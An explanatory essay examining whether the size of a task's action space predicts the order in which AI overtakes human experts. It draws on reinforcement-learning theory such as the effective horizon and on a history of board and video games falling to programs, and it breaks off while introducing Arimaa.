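# Does action-space size predict where AI will first exceed human experts?

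## What is an action space, and what does the claim say?

The action space of a task is the set of choices open to an agent, human or machine, at one step. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, a Go player has a few hundred, and a driver can turn the steering wheel by any amount. A common rule of thumb in AI forecasting holds that machines overtake human experts first in narrow domains, where the choices are few and discrete and feedback comes fast. If that is right, a forecaster can use a task's structure to estimate how early AI will exceed experts at it relative to other tasks. The estimate would matter most for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, because the order in which they arrive determines which defences the world needs first.

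The standard example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, long before any program could write a competent essay. But chess moves are few and discrete, and the results come quickly, so we can't tell from chess which of these features mattered, or whether any did.

### The terms, on a chessboard

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on the subject distinguishes discrete action spaces, which have a finite number of moves, from continuous ones, where an action is a list of real numbers, as in controlling a robot.

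The branching factor of a game is the average number of legal moves per turn. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts it at about 35 for chess. Two turns, one by each player, therefore allow about 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences of moves, and d turns allow about 35ᵈ, which is roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁵ for ten turns.

The search space is the set of all complete sequences or, for a task with a written answer, all complete answers. It grows exponentially with length. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that chess has 10¹²⁰ possible games, assuming about 30 legal moves a turn and 40 moves a side. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

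Writers on games often instead quote the number of possible positions, or state space. This is much smaller than the number of possible move sequences, because many sequences lead to the same position. Plaat gives 10⁴⁷ positions for chess. Games with similar numbers of actions per turn can have very different state spaces. In Plaat's figures, backgammon and Go both offer about 250 actions a turn, but backgammon has 10²⁰ positions and Go has 10¹⁷⁰.

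The horizon is the number of steps from the start of a task to its end, which is about 80 turns in Shannon's typical game. It differs from the "time horizon" in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. There, the term means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on its own with 50% probability.

Feedback is any signal of how good an action or answer was. The rules of chess provide only one such signal, the result of the game. It is sparse, because it comes once every 80 turns or so, but fast, because two copies of a program can play a whole game in seconds. Programmers can make feedback denser by scoring positions during the game. Shannon proposed scoring them partly by material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, which gives a program a rough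 estimate of who is winning long before checkmate.

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can check an answer. Checkmate takes a moment to confirm, but it is harder to confirm that a quiet move in the middle of the game was the best one. Shannon knew of no practical general method for telling whether a position is won, drawn or lost.

### One task, several sizes

We can count the moves in chess because the rules define what a move is. Most tasks have no such rules, so the size of their action space depends on who describes them.

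A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, treat each next token as an action, so the action space is the model's whole vocabulary, which is 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama-3. With a vocabulary rounded to 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible answers 500 tokens long, far more than the usual estimates for chess. But the model doesn't choose among whole answers. It chooses one token from 100,000, 500 times, so the options along the way add up to 50 million. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives both counts, the first as vocabulary size to the power of answer length and the second as vocabulary size times answer length.

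| How one describes a 500-token answer | Choices at each step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 10²⁵⁰⁰ | 1 |
| A series of tokens | 100,000 | 500 |
| A series of yes-or-no choices | 2 | 8,500 |

Researchers use the top two rows in practice. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls them the completion-level and token-level views. The bottom row is also possible, because seventeen yes-or-no choices have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible outcomes, enough to pick out any token. The same method reduces the action space of any finite discrete task to two, but lengthens the horizon. Action-space size alone therefore cannot determine where AI will first exceed human experts. A prediction also requires choosing how to describe each task and accounting for the horizon.

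How actions are described does affect training, though a smaller action space has not reliably meant better results. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained language models on human preferences and treated the entire answer as a single action. Performance held up and learning was faster. They attribute this to the model's earlier training on text, which gives it a strong prior, so nearly all the probability at each step falls on a few tokens. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares using the whole answer, the sentence, a short segment and the token as the action on the same task. Segments gave the best results, while sentences and single tokens generally did no better than the whole answer.

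Even whether an action space is discrete or continuous can depend on how we describe it. Amazon's DeepRacer is a model car that drives itself, and AWS's *Action space and reward function* explains two ways to train it. The same car can choose from a fixed set of speeds and directions or from a continuous range.

Builders of famous game programs have used this freedom. *Game-TARS* (2025) notes that early superhuman agents relied on highly specialised action spaces, such as the small discrete set with which DeepMind's DQN learned Atari video games. A small action space may therefore be an engineering choice that contributed to a success, rather than a property of the task. A fair test of the rule has to fix the description of the action space beforehand, as legal moves for a board game, tokens for a language model, or motor commands for a robot.

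### Three predictions in one

With the description fixed, the rule of thumb breaks into three predictions. Each concerns tasks that are otherwise alike.

1. Small before large: AI exceeds experts earlier where there are fewer choices at each step.
2. Discrete before continuous: AI exceeds experts earlier where the choices are separate options than where they shade into one another.
3. Fast before slow: AI exceeds experts earlier where the verdict on an action or answer comes quickly.

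Evidence against the small-before-large claim would be AI exceeding experts at tasks with huge action spaces before it does so at comparable tasks with tiny ones. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports roughly this kind of evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. The games offer seven actions by the paper's count, far fewer than a typical position in chess or Go, yet an agent called AERA left 19 of the 25 public games unsolved. Eight of the games that had gone unsolved needed only one action, repeated 50 to 200 times, and the agent's difficulty was finding out which action mattered.

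This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single agent's failure and the human baseline in these games is not expert-level. A defender of the rule could also point out that seven options over 50 steps make about 10⁴² sequences, so a small action space can produce a large search space. That is a fair reply, but it replaces the action space with the search space as the predictor.

One prediction is that AI will exceed human experts at discrete tasks before continuous ones. It would be evidence against this if programs beat champions at steering or flying before other programs beat experts at discrete tasks of similar length and with equally good data. The prediction could also come true for a reason other than continuity, because continuous tasks are often physical, and robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. If the lag disappears when the same task is moved into an accurate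 simulator, continuity did not cause it.

The fast-before-slow prediction would fail if AI overtook experts at decisions whose results take months to appear before it did so at tasks scored instantly. Stored examples complicate this test. These are recorded correct answers or human behaviour, and a model can learn from them without acting. Where many exist, a task with slow feedback in the world may have no such delay in training, because the results have already been recorded. The prediction can be defended by counting only how fast feedback reaches the learner, but then the forecaster needs to know what data exist as well as how the task is structured.

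Each prediction is a rule of thumb, so it allows some exceptions. It would fail if the order in which AI overtakes human experts in different domains looked unrelated to the feature it relies on, or if another feature clearly predicted that order better.

### What it means to exceed experts

All these tests need dates, which depend on what counts as winning. A crossing is the date when AI first exceeds a stated expert baseline under stated conditions. The baseline is the measured performance of human experts, which may mean the median professional, the best person alive or a team of specialists. The conditions may allow the AI unlimited practice and money, or limit it to the time or budget the humans had.

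In chess, the date when AI exceeds human experts depends heavily on which experts it is compared with. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counts about four decades between the programs that beat beginners and the one that beat Kasparov. Programs passed the median expert somewhere in between. In a field where human ability varies less, a program might pass the median expert and the best one within a year or two. These differences between fields can change which field AI masters first. As a hypothetical example, if AI passed the median expert in 1980 and the best in 2000 in field A, but in 1990 and 1995 in field B, then field A would come first when measured against the median expert, but second when measured against the best.

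The date of the crossing also depends on the hardware budget. Plaat reports that Deep Blue used 480 special chips and examined 200 million positions a second. In 2006 another program, Deep Fritz, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a computer with one dual-core processor, examining 8 million positions a second. So the crossing came in 1997 with no limit on hardware, and some years later on a machine that a chess club could afford. It is also debatable whether a lone champion was the right opponent, since three grandmasters had supplied Deep Blue's opening library. A team of grandmasters consulting one another would have been harder to beat.

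Practice time makes the biggest difference, and video games show it best. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports on a paper by Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues. A program that learns by curiosity may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while an average player usually works out even new mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which AI must win the hundred most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without prior training on them and in roughly the time a person would take. They think AI is nowhere near passing it. *AI GameStore* (2026) similarly compares models with a typical human player who has had the same amount of play. Video games are therefore an early case of AI surpassing people if its practice is unlimited, but the question is still open if it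 gets only as much practice as a person.

### Who makes the claim

The full claim is more a rule of thumb than a published thesis. Published versions contain parts of it, and they emphasize clear goals and good feedback more than the size of the action space.

The oldest is Shannon's. He thought chess an ideal place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined and its discrete structure suits digital computers. His reasons cover discreteness and, because the goal is unmistakable, something close to verifiability. He wanted a problem "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult", which does not suggest a preference for the smallest. Palanisamy, in the programming textbook *Hands-On Intelligent Agents with OpenAI Gym*, makes the point about discreteness most plainly, writing that problems with discrete action spaces are relatively easy compared with continuous ones. According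 to Popular Science, Togelius and colleagues attribute AI's victories in games to clear constraints and fairly simple goals.

Other forecasters don't use action-space size. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes an approach based on the human brain, the training data available in each domain and the cost of reward signals. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, bases his prediction on how easily people can check a solution.

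Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, comes close to reversing the claim about size. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. This conflicts with the claim less than it seems to, because a small action space can produce a massive search space, as it does in chess. Hassabis was also describing where learning is useful, which is a different question from where AI will first exceed human experts, since a problem small enough to enumerate can be solved without learning.

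Some research on training language models by reinforcement learning treats the size of the action space as a central problem. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) proposes that it is a core cause of unstable training, since vocabularies of 32,000 or 50,000 tokens are orders of magnitude larger than the action spaces these methods usually handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tests a related idea. When its experiments cut the output vocabulary of translation models from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000, reinforcement learning moved substantially more probability towards the top-ranked tokens. This is evidence that size can affect how efficiently one method trains one kind of model, but it doesn't show in which fields AI will first exceed human experts.

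## Why would more possible actions make a task harder to learn?

The theoretical case for expecting AI to exceed human experts first on tasks with small action spaces is that these tasks have fewer possible action sequences. If a task offers A actions at each of T steps, there are Aᵀ possible sequences, and a learner with no hint about which one is right may have to try a large share of them. A combination lock shows how quickly the number of tries can grow, and how much it can shrink without any change to the action space.

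### A ten-digit lock

Suppose a lock has ten wheels, each showing the digits 0 to 9, and opens for only one code. Setting a wheel counts as one step, so A and T are both 10, and there are 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible codes. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failed try rules out just one code. Someone who never repeats a code will need about 5 billion tries on average.

Now suppose each wheel of the lock clicks when it reaches the right digit, so a thief can work on one wheel at a time. The right digit is equally likely to come up on any of the ten tries, so each wheel takes 5.5 tries on average and the whole lock takes about 55.

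Prior knowledge helps in a similar way. Suppose the lock doesn't click, so the feedback is all-or-nothing, but wear on the wheels narrows each one to two plausible digits. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes, and the thief needs about 500 tries on average. The same lock, with the same action space, can therefore take 5 billion tries, 500 or 55, depending on the feedback and what the thief already knows.

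The number of steps matters too, as it did with tokens. A lock with ten wheels of ten digits has 10¹⁰ codes. Putting 100 symbols on each wheel raises that to 10²⁰, and so does using twenty wheels instead of ten. Squaring the number of actions available at each step therefore increases the number of possible sequences as much as doubling the number of steps.

### The worst case

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that among deterministic tasks, where the same actions always have the same results, the lock without clicks is about as hard as possible. If a task has T steps and A possible actions at each, a learner needs at most about T × Aᵀ/2 steps in total for an even chance of finding the best sequence, because it can try a random half of the sequences and keep the best.

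They also prove that any learner, however clever, needs almost that many steps on some task. The proof uses Aᵀ tasks that differ only in which sequence earns a reward, and give that reward only at the last step. Until the learner happens on the rewarded sequence, each failed attempt rules out only one task, because the remaining tasks all look identical. For the lock, this comes to about 50 billion wheel settings.

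The theorem supports the rule of thumb only for tasks that resemble the lock. In most tasks, different sequences of actions can lead to the same situation, or state, so a learner can record which actions it has tried in each state and seek out the ones it hasn't. With S possible states, there are at most S × A combinations of state and action to try. Each takes at most one attempt of T steps to reach, so trying them all takes at most S × A × T steps.

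In a maze with 100 squares, four moves and a limit of 50 steps, this bound is 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 steps, but there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of moves. Doubling the number of moves would double the bound and multiply the number of sequences by about 10¹⁵. Extra actions can therefore add fairly few steps for a learner that explores systematically.

But S can itself grow exponentially. Every partly entered code on the lock is a separate state, so there are more than a billion states. S × A × T is then about 10¹¹ steps, which is no better than trying codes at random.

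### The effective horizon

Popular reinforcement-learning algorithms mostly explore by trying actions more or less at random, then do more of what worked. In theory this can be exponentially slow, yet these algorithms learn many games quickly and fail completely at others. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a measure that would separate the two groups of games.

They started from a surprising fact about random play. In 104 of the 155 tasks they studied, the best action at every point was simply the one with the highest average score if all later actions were random. A learner could therefore play perfectly by finding out how well random play goes after each option. They built a simple algorithm on this idea and named it GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It works as follows:

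1. From the starting point, try every possible sequence of k actions, of which there are Aᵏ.
2. After each sequence, finish the task with random actions. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and commit to its first action.
4. Move on one step and repeat, until all T actions are in place.

GORP makes T decisions. For each decision, it tests Aᵏ sequences m times each, and every attempt lasts T steps, so the total is T² × Aᵏ × m steps. Laidlaw and colleagues combine k and m into one number, the effective horizon H, by writing m as a power of A. With ten actions, k = 1 and m = 100, H is 1 + 2 = 3, because 100 is 10². The total becomes T²Aᴴ, with k and m chosen to make H as small as possible. The exponent is now H instead of the task's full length T, and H can be much smaller.

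The difficulty of learning then depends on m, the number of random attempts needed to tell a good action from a bad one. Ignoring some smaller factors, m is at most about Q × V ÷ Δ², where Q is the average reward after an action when random play follows, V is the best total reward available, and Δ is the gap between the best action's average and the runner-up's. Three versions of the lock illustrate this.

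With a sparse reward, the lock gives one point if it opens and nothing otherwise. After a correct first digit, random play opens it once in 10⁹ attempts, so Q and Δ are both 10⁻⁹ and V is 1. This makes m about 10⁹ and the effective horizon H about 10, the full length of the task. H is no better than the worst case because random play provides almost no information.

With a dense reward, the lock gives a point for each correct digit, as long as all the earlier ones were correct too. A correct first digit now scores at least one point more than a wrong one, so Δ is at least 1, while Q is below 2 and V is 10. That makes m about 20 and H about 2.3. The bound falls to roughly 20,000 steps, not counting the smaller factors.

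**Delayed reward.** The lock gives the same points, but only after the tenth digit. The delay doesn't change Q, V, Δ or H. A thief still learns from each try how many leading digits were right, and so can open the lock in about 55 tries by varying the first digit until the score rises, then the second, and so on.

The delayed case matters for the fast-before-slow prediction because, in this theory, late feedback doesn't make a task much harder as long as it gives credit for partial success. But the delay here is counted in steps within one attempt, not in calendar time. If each attempt took a month, even 55 attempts would take more than four years.

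Laidlaw and colleagues also work through the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. With three actions, the worst-case bound is more than 10²⁵ steps. They calculate that H is at most 10.2, which puts T²Aᴴ at around 180 million. Two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, each solved the task in under 1.5 million steps. The new bound therefore still overestimates the steps needed by a factor of over 100, compared with about 10¹⁹ for the worst-case bound.

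### Testing the formula on 155 tasks

To test more than one game, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. They enumerated every state of every task, which let them calculate each bound exactly, and then ran PPO for five million steps on each task. PPO found the best possible strategy in 95 of the 155.

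The table compares five ways of predicting how well PPO would do. One is the covering length, L, which is the number of attempts after which random play has probably tried every action in every state. Another is the planning window, W, which is how many steps ahead a learner must count rewards to choose well if it ignores all later rewards.

| Predictor | Formula | Rank correlation with steps PPO needed | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
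|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T × Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 63% |
| Systematic exploration | S × A × T | 0.26 | 67% |
| Covering length | T × L | 0.35 | 72% |
| Planning window | T²Aᵂ | 0.69 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | T²Aᴴ | 0.81 | 86% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a formula ranked the tasks exactly by how difficult they were for PPO. The correlation column covers only the 95 tasks that PPO solved. The accuracy column covers all 155, and there the worst-case bound did hardly better than always predicting success, which would have been right 61% of the time. The effective horizon did about as well as one could hope. Its correlation with PPO's results was slightly higher than that of DQN, an actual learning algorithm, at 0.77.

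On these tasks, difficulty was predicted well by what random play reveals about the rewards, but poorly by the number of actions or steps. This is evidence against using action-space size on its own, but it is weaker than it looks in the table, for a few reasons.

The most important limitation is that the tasks had only 3 to 18 actions. The number of actions varied too little to explain much, so we can't use BRIDGE to compare a task with 18 actions to one with 18,000. The researchers also cut some tasks short to keep the number of states manageable, so the task length, T, was partly their choice rather than a feature of the game.

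The best-performing formula still includes A, the number of actions. Doubling A multiplies the bound by four if H stays at 2, and by about 1,000 if H stays at 10. The theory therefore implies that size still matters and adds the most difficulty where feedback is uninformative. A task with many actions and helpful feedback can be easier to learn than one with few actions and no helpful feedback.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their analysis leaves out continuous actions, so it doesn't bear on the discrete-before-continuous prediction. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one, which is much of what makes neural networks useful. Calculating H requires a complete table of the task's states. Nobody could draw up such a table for writing a persuasive essay or breaking into a computer network, so a forecaster would have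 to estimate H by judgement.

The formula had some success predicting the effects of interventions. Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, making 77 new versions, and compared the predicted change in difficulty with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is moderate at best. For DQN, the planning window was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. They also started PPO from an already trained strategy in 82 tasks. Replacing random play with that strategy in the calculation predicted the effect well. A prior, such as a language model's pretraining, enters the theory in the same way.

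### When the environment is unpredictable

GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is impossible in most real tasks. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding randomness to the BRIDGE tasks. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one.

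The new algorithm, SQIRL, still explores at random, but it trains a neural network on all the states it has seen to predict how well random play will go after each action, instead of averaging many attempts from one state. This adds the generalisation that the earlier theory lacked. In more than half of the altered tasks, choosing actions by the results of random play was still nearly optimal.

PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and the original GORP only 26. On tasks that both SQIRL and PPO solved, the numbers of steps they needed had a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. SQIRL never succeeded where PPO and DQN both failed. This suggests that the standard algorithms succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL, which is that a little lookahead on top of random play is often enough. This evidence is less direct than the earlier test because it compares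 algorithms with each other rather than with a formula. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each task. The bound they prove for SQIRL still has A raised to the power of an effective horizon.

### Adding and removing buttons

Comparing different games can't isolate the effect of action-space size, because games differ in many other ways. A cleaner test is to vary the number of available actions within the same game. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki ran this test in several environments and got mixed results (*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

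In a toy task that involved reaching a goal on a flat surface, agents that steered like a tank learned more slowly as they got more buttons, as the counting argument predicts. In Atari games, giving agents all 18 buttons instead of only those the game uses, which can be as few as four, made no clear difference. In the racing game Enduro, agents with every button did better, although the extra buttons added nothing new. In the harder scenarios of the shooting game Doom, more buttons improved the results, presumably because moving sideways and backwards is useful in a fight.

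Size mattered more in StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic actions, many of which are unavailable at any given moment. Blocking the unavailable actions was crucial for learning to build soldiers and helped a lot in learning to gather resources. It made no difference in two simpler exercises, collecting objects and fighting a small battle.

One result shows that the kind of action can matter more than the number. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly. Walking backwards adds little to the number of actions, but an agent that presses buttons at random will keep undoing its own progress if one of them is "back". In terms of the effective horizon, the agent then learns less from random play about which actions are good.

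Kanervisto and colleagues also found some evidence that continuous actions are harder. Replacing the turn buttons with continuous mouse control prevented learning in all but the simplest Doom task. In the toy task, however, continuous control was slowest with one software library but beat the tank controls with another, so the software may cause part of the difficulty.

### How programs handle huge action sets

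The counting argument assumes that a learner must treat every action as a separate unknown. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this.

The first is to split one big choice into a series of small ones, just as a choice of token can become seventeen yes-or-no choices. Metz, Ibarz and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL*, used this method to control simulated bodies, including a humanoid, by setting one control at a time, with each choice depending on the ones before it. The extra steps made learning considerably harder until they trained a second value estimate that treated all the small choices as one action. They argue that the method can still work because many tasks have large regions of good solutions, so a learner needn't search the whole space. *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network*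 (2025) also chooses actions one dimension at a time.

A second way is to place similar actions close together, so that when the program learns about one, it also learns something about its neighbours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) represents each action as a point in space. The program first picks an ideal point, which usually doesn't match any real action. It then looks up the nearest real actions, estimates the value of each and takes the best.

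Taking only the nearest action worked in a task called cart-pole, where the program pushes a cart to balance a pole, because the million possible actions were just slightly different strengths of push. In a simulated recommendation system with 13,138 items, the program failed to learn if it considered only the nearest item. Neighbouring items may appeal to quite different customers. This task was harder despite having far fewer actions, because its actions were less alike.

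Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also ran a test in which more actions made learning easier. A program had to cross a grid by moving right or down while avoiding puddles. With only two actions, choosing one move at a time, it struggled to find a stable strategy. It learned faster when it chose 20 moves at once, which gave it 2²⁰, or about a million, actions. The route takes 100 moves, so choosing 20 at a time reduced the number of decisions from 100 to five. The researchers suspect that the two-action version suffered because many places on the map looked the same to the program, which makes frequent decisions harder to learn.

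A program using Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' method still has to find good actions. In the larger recommendation tasks, programs that explored uniformly at random typically reached about half the performance of programs that explored within a list of likely items. They conclude that exploration remains an issue for a program that has to learn from scratch, though they think real systems can usually start from existing knowledge.

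A third way is to consider only a few promising candidates. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead using a model it has learned, originally had to list every action at each point of its search, which is hard when the action space is continuous or very large (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes a modified version in which the neural network draws a small sample of actions and the search considers only those.

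Go on a full-size board has 362 actions, counting passing, and a search that sampled 50 of them played almost as well as one that considered them all. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling three of the 18 actions was nearly enough to match the full search, but sampling two was not. These are single training runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. The same method learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 controls, and it outperformed earlier programs after less than a tenth as much practice.

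Sampling works because the network has learned which moves are worth considering, much as AlphaGo's move-proposing network had. If the program drew 50 Go moves at random, the best move would be among them only about one time in seven. A trained program therefore effectively chooses among fewer than the 362 legal moves, and that effective number shrinks as training goes on.

In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) combined these ideas and trained programs on mazes, scheduling, stock control and film recommendations with up to 10³⁶ actions. Their program picks an ideal point, samples as few as 40 actions around it and takes the one with the highest estimated value. In the maze and recommendation tasks, the number of actions grew exponentially from the small version to the large one, but the program needed only two to four times as many attempts to reach a similar level.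 This suggests that difficulty does not rise in proportion to the number of actions.

These successes all depend on some structure among the actions. Hoppe and colleagues can guarantee improvement only where similar actions have similar value, as when ordering 101 items for a warehouse works out about as well as ordering 100. They also got good results on film recommendations, where the order of the options means nothing, but only in experiments, without a proof. None of these methods would help with the lock that doesn't click, because a code with nine correct digits fails in exactly the same way as a code with none. Similar codes give no clues and there are no promising candidates to sample, so the average remains 5 billion tries.

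## Did games fall to machines in order of size?

Programs overtook people at games only loosely in order of size. For classic board games, the order roughly matched the number of possible positions, but not the number of moves a player can choose from. For later games with hidden information, size hardly predicts the order. Programs reached expert level at StarCraft II, which has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, three years before they did at Stratego, which has about 22.

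The table lists eleven games by the date programs caught up with strong human players. The sizes for chess, Go and Arimaa come from Wu's *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa* (2011), and those for backgammon come from Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). *OLIVAW* (2021) gives the number of moves in Othello, and *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), by Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, gives the number of positions in checkers. Most of the sizes for the last five games are counts by AI developers, who don't all count the same thing.

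| Game | Choices per turn | Positions | Type of action | Hidden information | When programs caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 20 after the roll, 420 counting the dice | 10²⁰ | Discrete | No, but dice | 1991–95, near parity |
| Checkers | 3 to 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ | Discrete | No | 1994–96 |
| Chess | 35 | 10⁴⁷ | Discrete | No | May 1997 |
| Othello | 10 | 10²⁸ | Discrete | No | August 1997 |
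| Arimaa | 16,000 | 10⁴³ | Discrete | No | April 2015 |
| Go | 250 | 10¹⁷² | Discrete | No | October 2015 to March 2016 |
| No-limit poker, two players | Thousands of bet sizes | 10¹⁶¹ decision points | Discrete | Yes | January 2017 |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | No standard count | Discrete, in real time | Yes | April 2019, with restrictions |
| StarCraft II | 10²⁶ | No standard count | Discrete, in real time | Yes | October 2019, top 0.2% of players |
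| Diplomacy | Over 10²⁰ | No standard count | Discrete | Yes | November 2022, top tenth of players |
| Stratego | 22 | 10¹¹⁵ | Discrete | Yes | 2022 for experts, 2025 for the best |

None of these games has continuous actions, so they can't show whether AI exceeds human experts at discrete tasks first. Contests such as drone racing are a better test.

Some of the dates are uncertain, including the one for checkers. Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, narrowly beat the program Chinook in 1992. He withdrew from their 1994 rematch after six draws because he was ill. Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, and his colleagues think the program was much stronger than any human by 1996, but nobody knows whether it would have beaten Tinsley.

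The Othello date probably reflects when someone arranged a match. Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in August 1997, three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. No Othello champion had played a match of several games against a strong program before, so programs may have been better than champions for years. Logistello also ran on an ordinary PC. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, it examined about 160,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. On equal hardware, a program would very likely have beaten the Othello champion well before one beat the chess champion.

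### How well does size predict the order?

For the six games without hidden information, the rank correlation between choices per turn and the date each game fell to machines depends on how we count backgammon's choices. The correlation is 0.26 if we count 420 choices per turn, and 0.66 if we count 20 on the grounds that players see the dice before they move. The number of positions correlates more strongly with date, at 0.83.

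Six games are too few to settle much. If checkers came before backgammon, the 0.26 would become 0.49. A random ordering would score 0.83 or more only about 3% of the time, but 0.83 was the best of several attempts, so it is weaker evidence than the 3% suggests. Arimaa also couldn't have been an early case, because it wasn't invented until 2002.

Versions of the same game give a cleaner comparison, and they support the prediction that smaller games fall first. In limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, the rules fix the size of each bet, so a player has at most three choices: fold, call or raise. A program called Polaris beat a team of professionals at the two-player version in 2008. No-limit hold'em has the same cards and hand rankings, but players can bet any amount they have. Programs did not beat professionals at no-limit until the winter of 2016–17.

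Go shows a similar pattern. The program Fuego won a game against a top professional on a 9 × 9 board in 2009, but no program beat a professional on the full 19 × 19 board until 2015. Games on a smaller board are also shorter, so the delay could be due as much to game length as to the number of available moves. Still, when the rules stay almost the same, having more choices seems to delay the point at which machines beat experts. Across different games, other features can easily outweigh this effect.

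The same is true of solving a game, or working out the result of perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw, after computations that began in 1989. *Othello is Solved* (2023), published 26 years after Logistello's victory, reports a solution that required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Checkers, the smaller of the two games, was solved first, but researchers had already solved Go-Moku (five in a row), which has about 210 moves a turn and 10¹⁰⁵ positions. van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that the difficulty of choosing correct moves matters more for solving a game than the number of positions.

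### Backgammon and the dice

Backgammon is the clearest exception among the older games. After rolling the dice, a player has about 20 legal moves. A program that looks ahead must also consider 21 possible rolls, for about 420 continuations per turn. Over two turns, that gives about 176,000 sequences, compared with 1,225 in chess. Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, concluded that the deep searches that worked in chess and checkers were not feasible in backgammon.

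His program, TD-Gammon, instead used a neural network to estimate how likely each side was to win from a given position. To choose a move, the program scored the position that each legal move would lead to and picked the move with the best score.

It learned by playing against itself, using a method called temporal-difference learning. After each turn it adjusted its earlier estimates towards its latest one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the actual result. A game between people lasts 50 to 60 turns and has one result, but this method gives the network something to correct at every turn.

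The network started with random settings, so its first games were nonsense and some lasted thousands of turns. Yet after 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of strategy played as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. He then added some hand-designed features, such as measures of how strong a blockade is, and the results improved further:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net loss | Loss per game |
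|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Three top players | 51 | 13 points | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | 7 points | 0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | 1 point | 0.03 |

This is near parity rather than a crossing, though Robertie thought the last version would be the favourite against anyone in a long session. Session length matters because dice can decide a short match. In 1979 an earlier program, BKG 9.8, beat the world champion 7–1, but the program's author, Hans Berliner, attributed the win largely to lucky rolls, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Robertie later estimated that BKG 9.8 would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

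Backgammon's dice created a large branching factor, so looking ahead took a lot of computation. This was much less of an obstacle for a program that learned to judge positions.

### Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in response to Deep Blue's victory. He wanted a game that people could enjoy playing with an ordinary chess set but that would be difficult for computers. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020.

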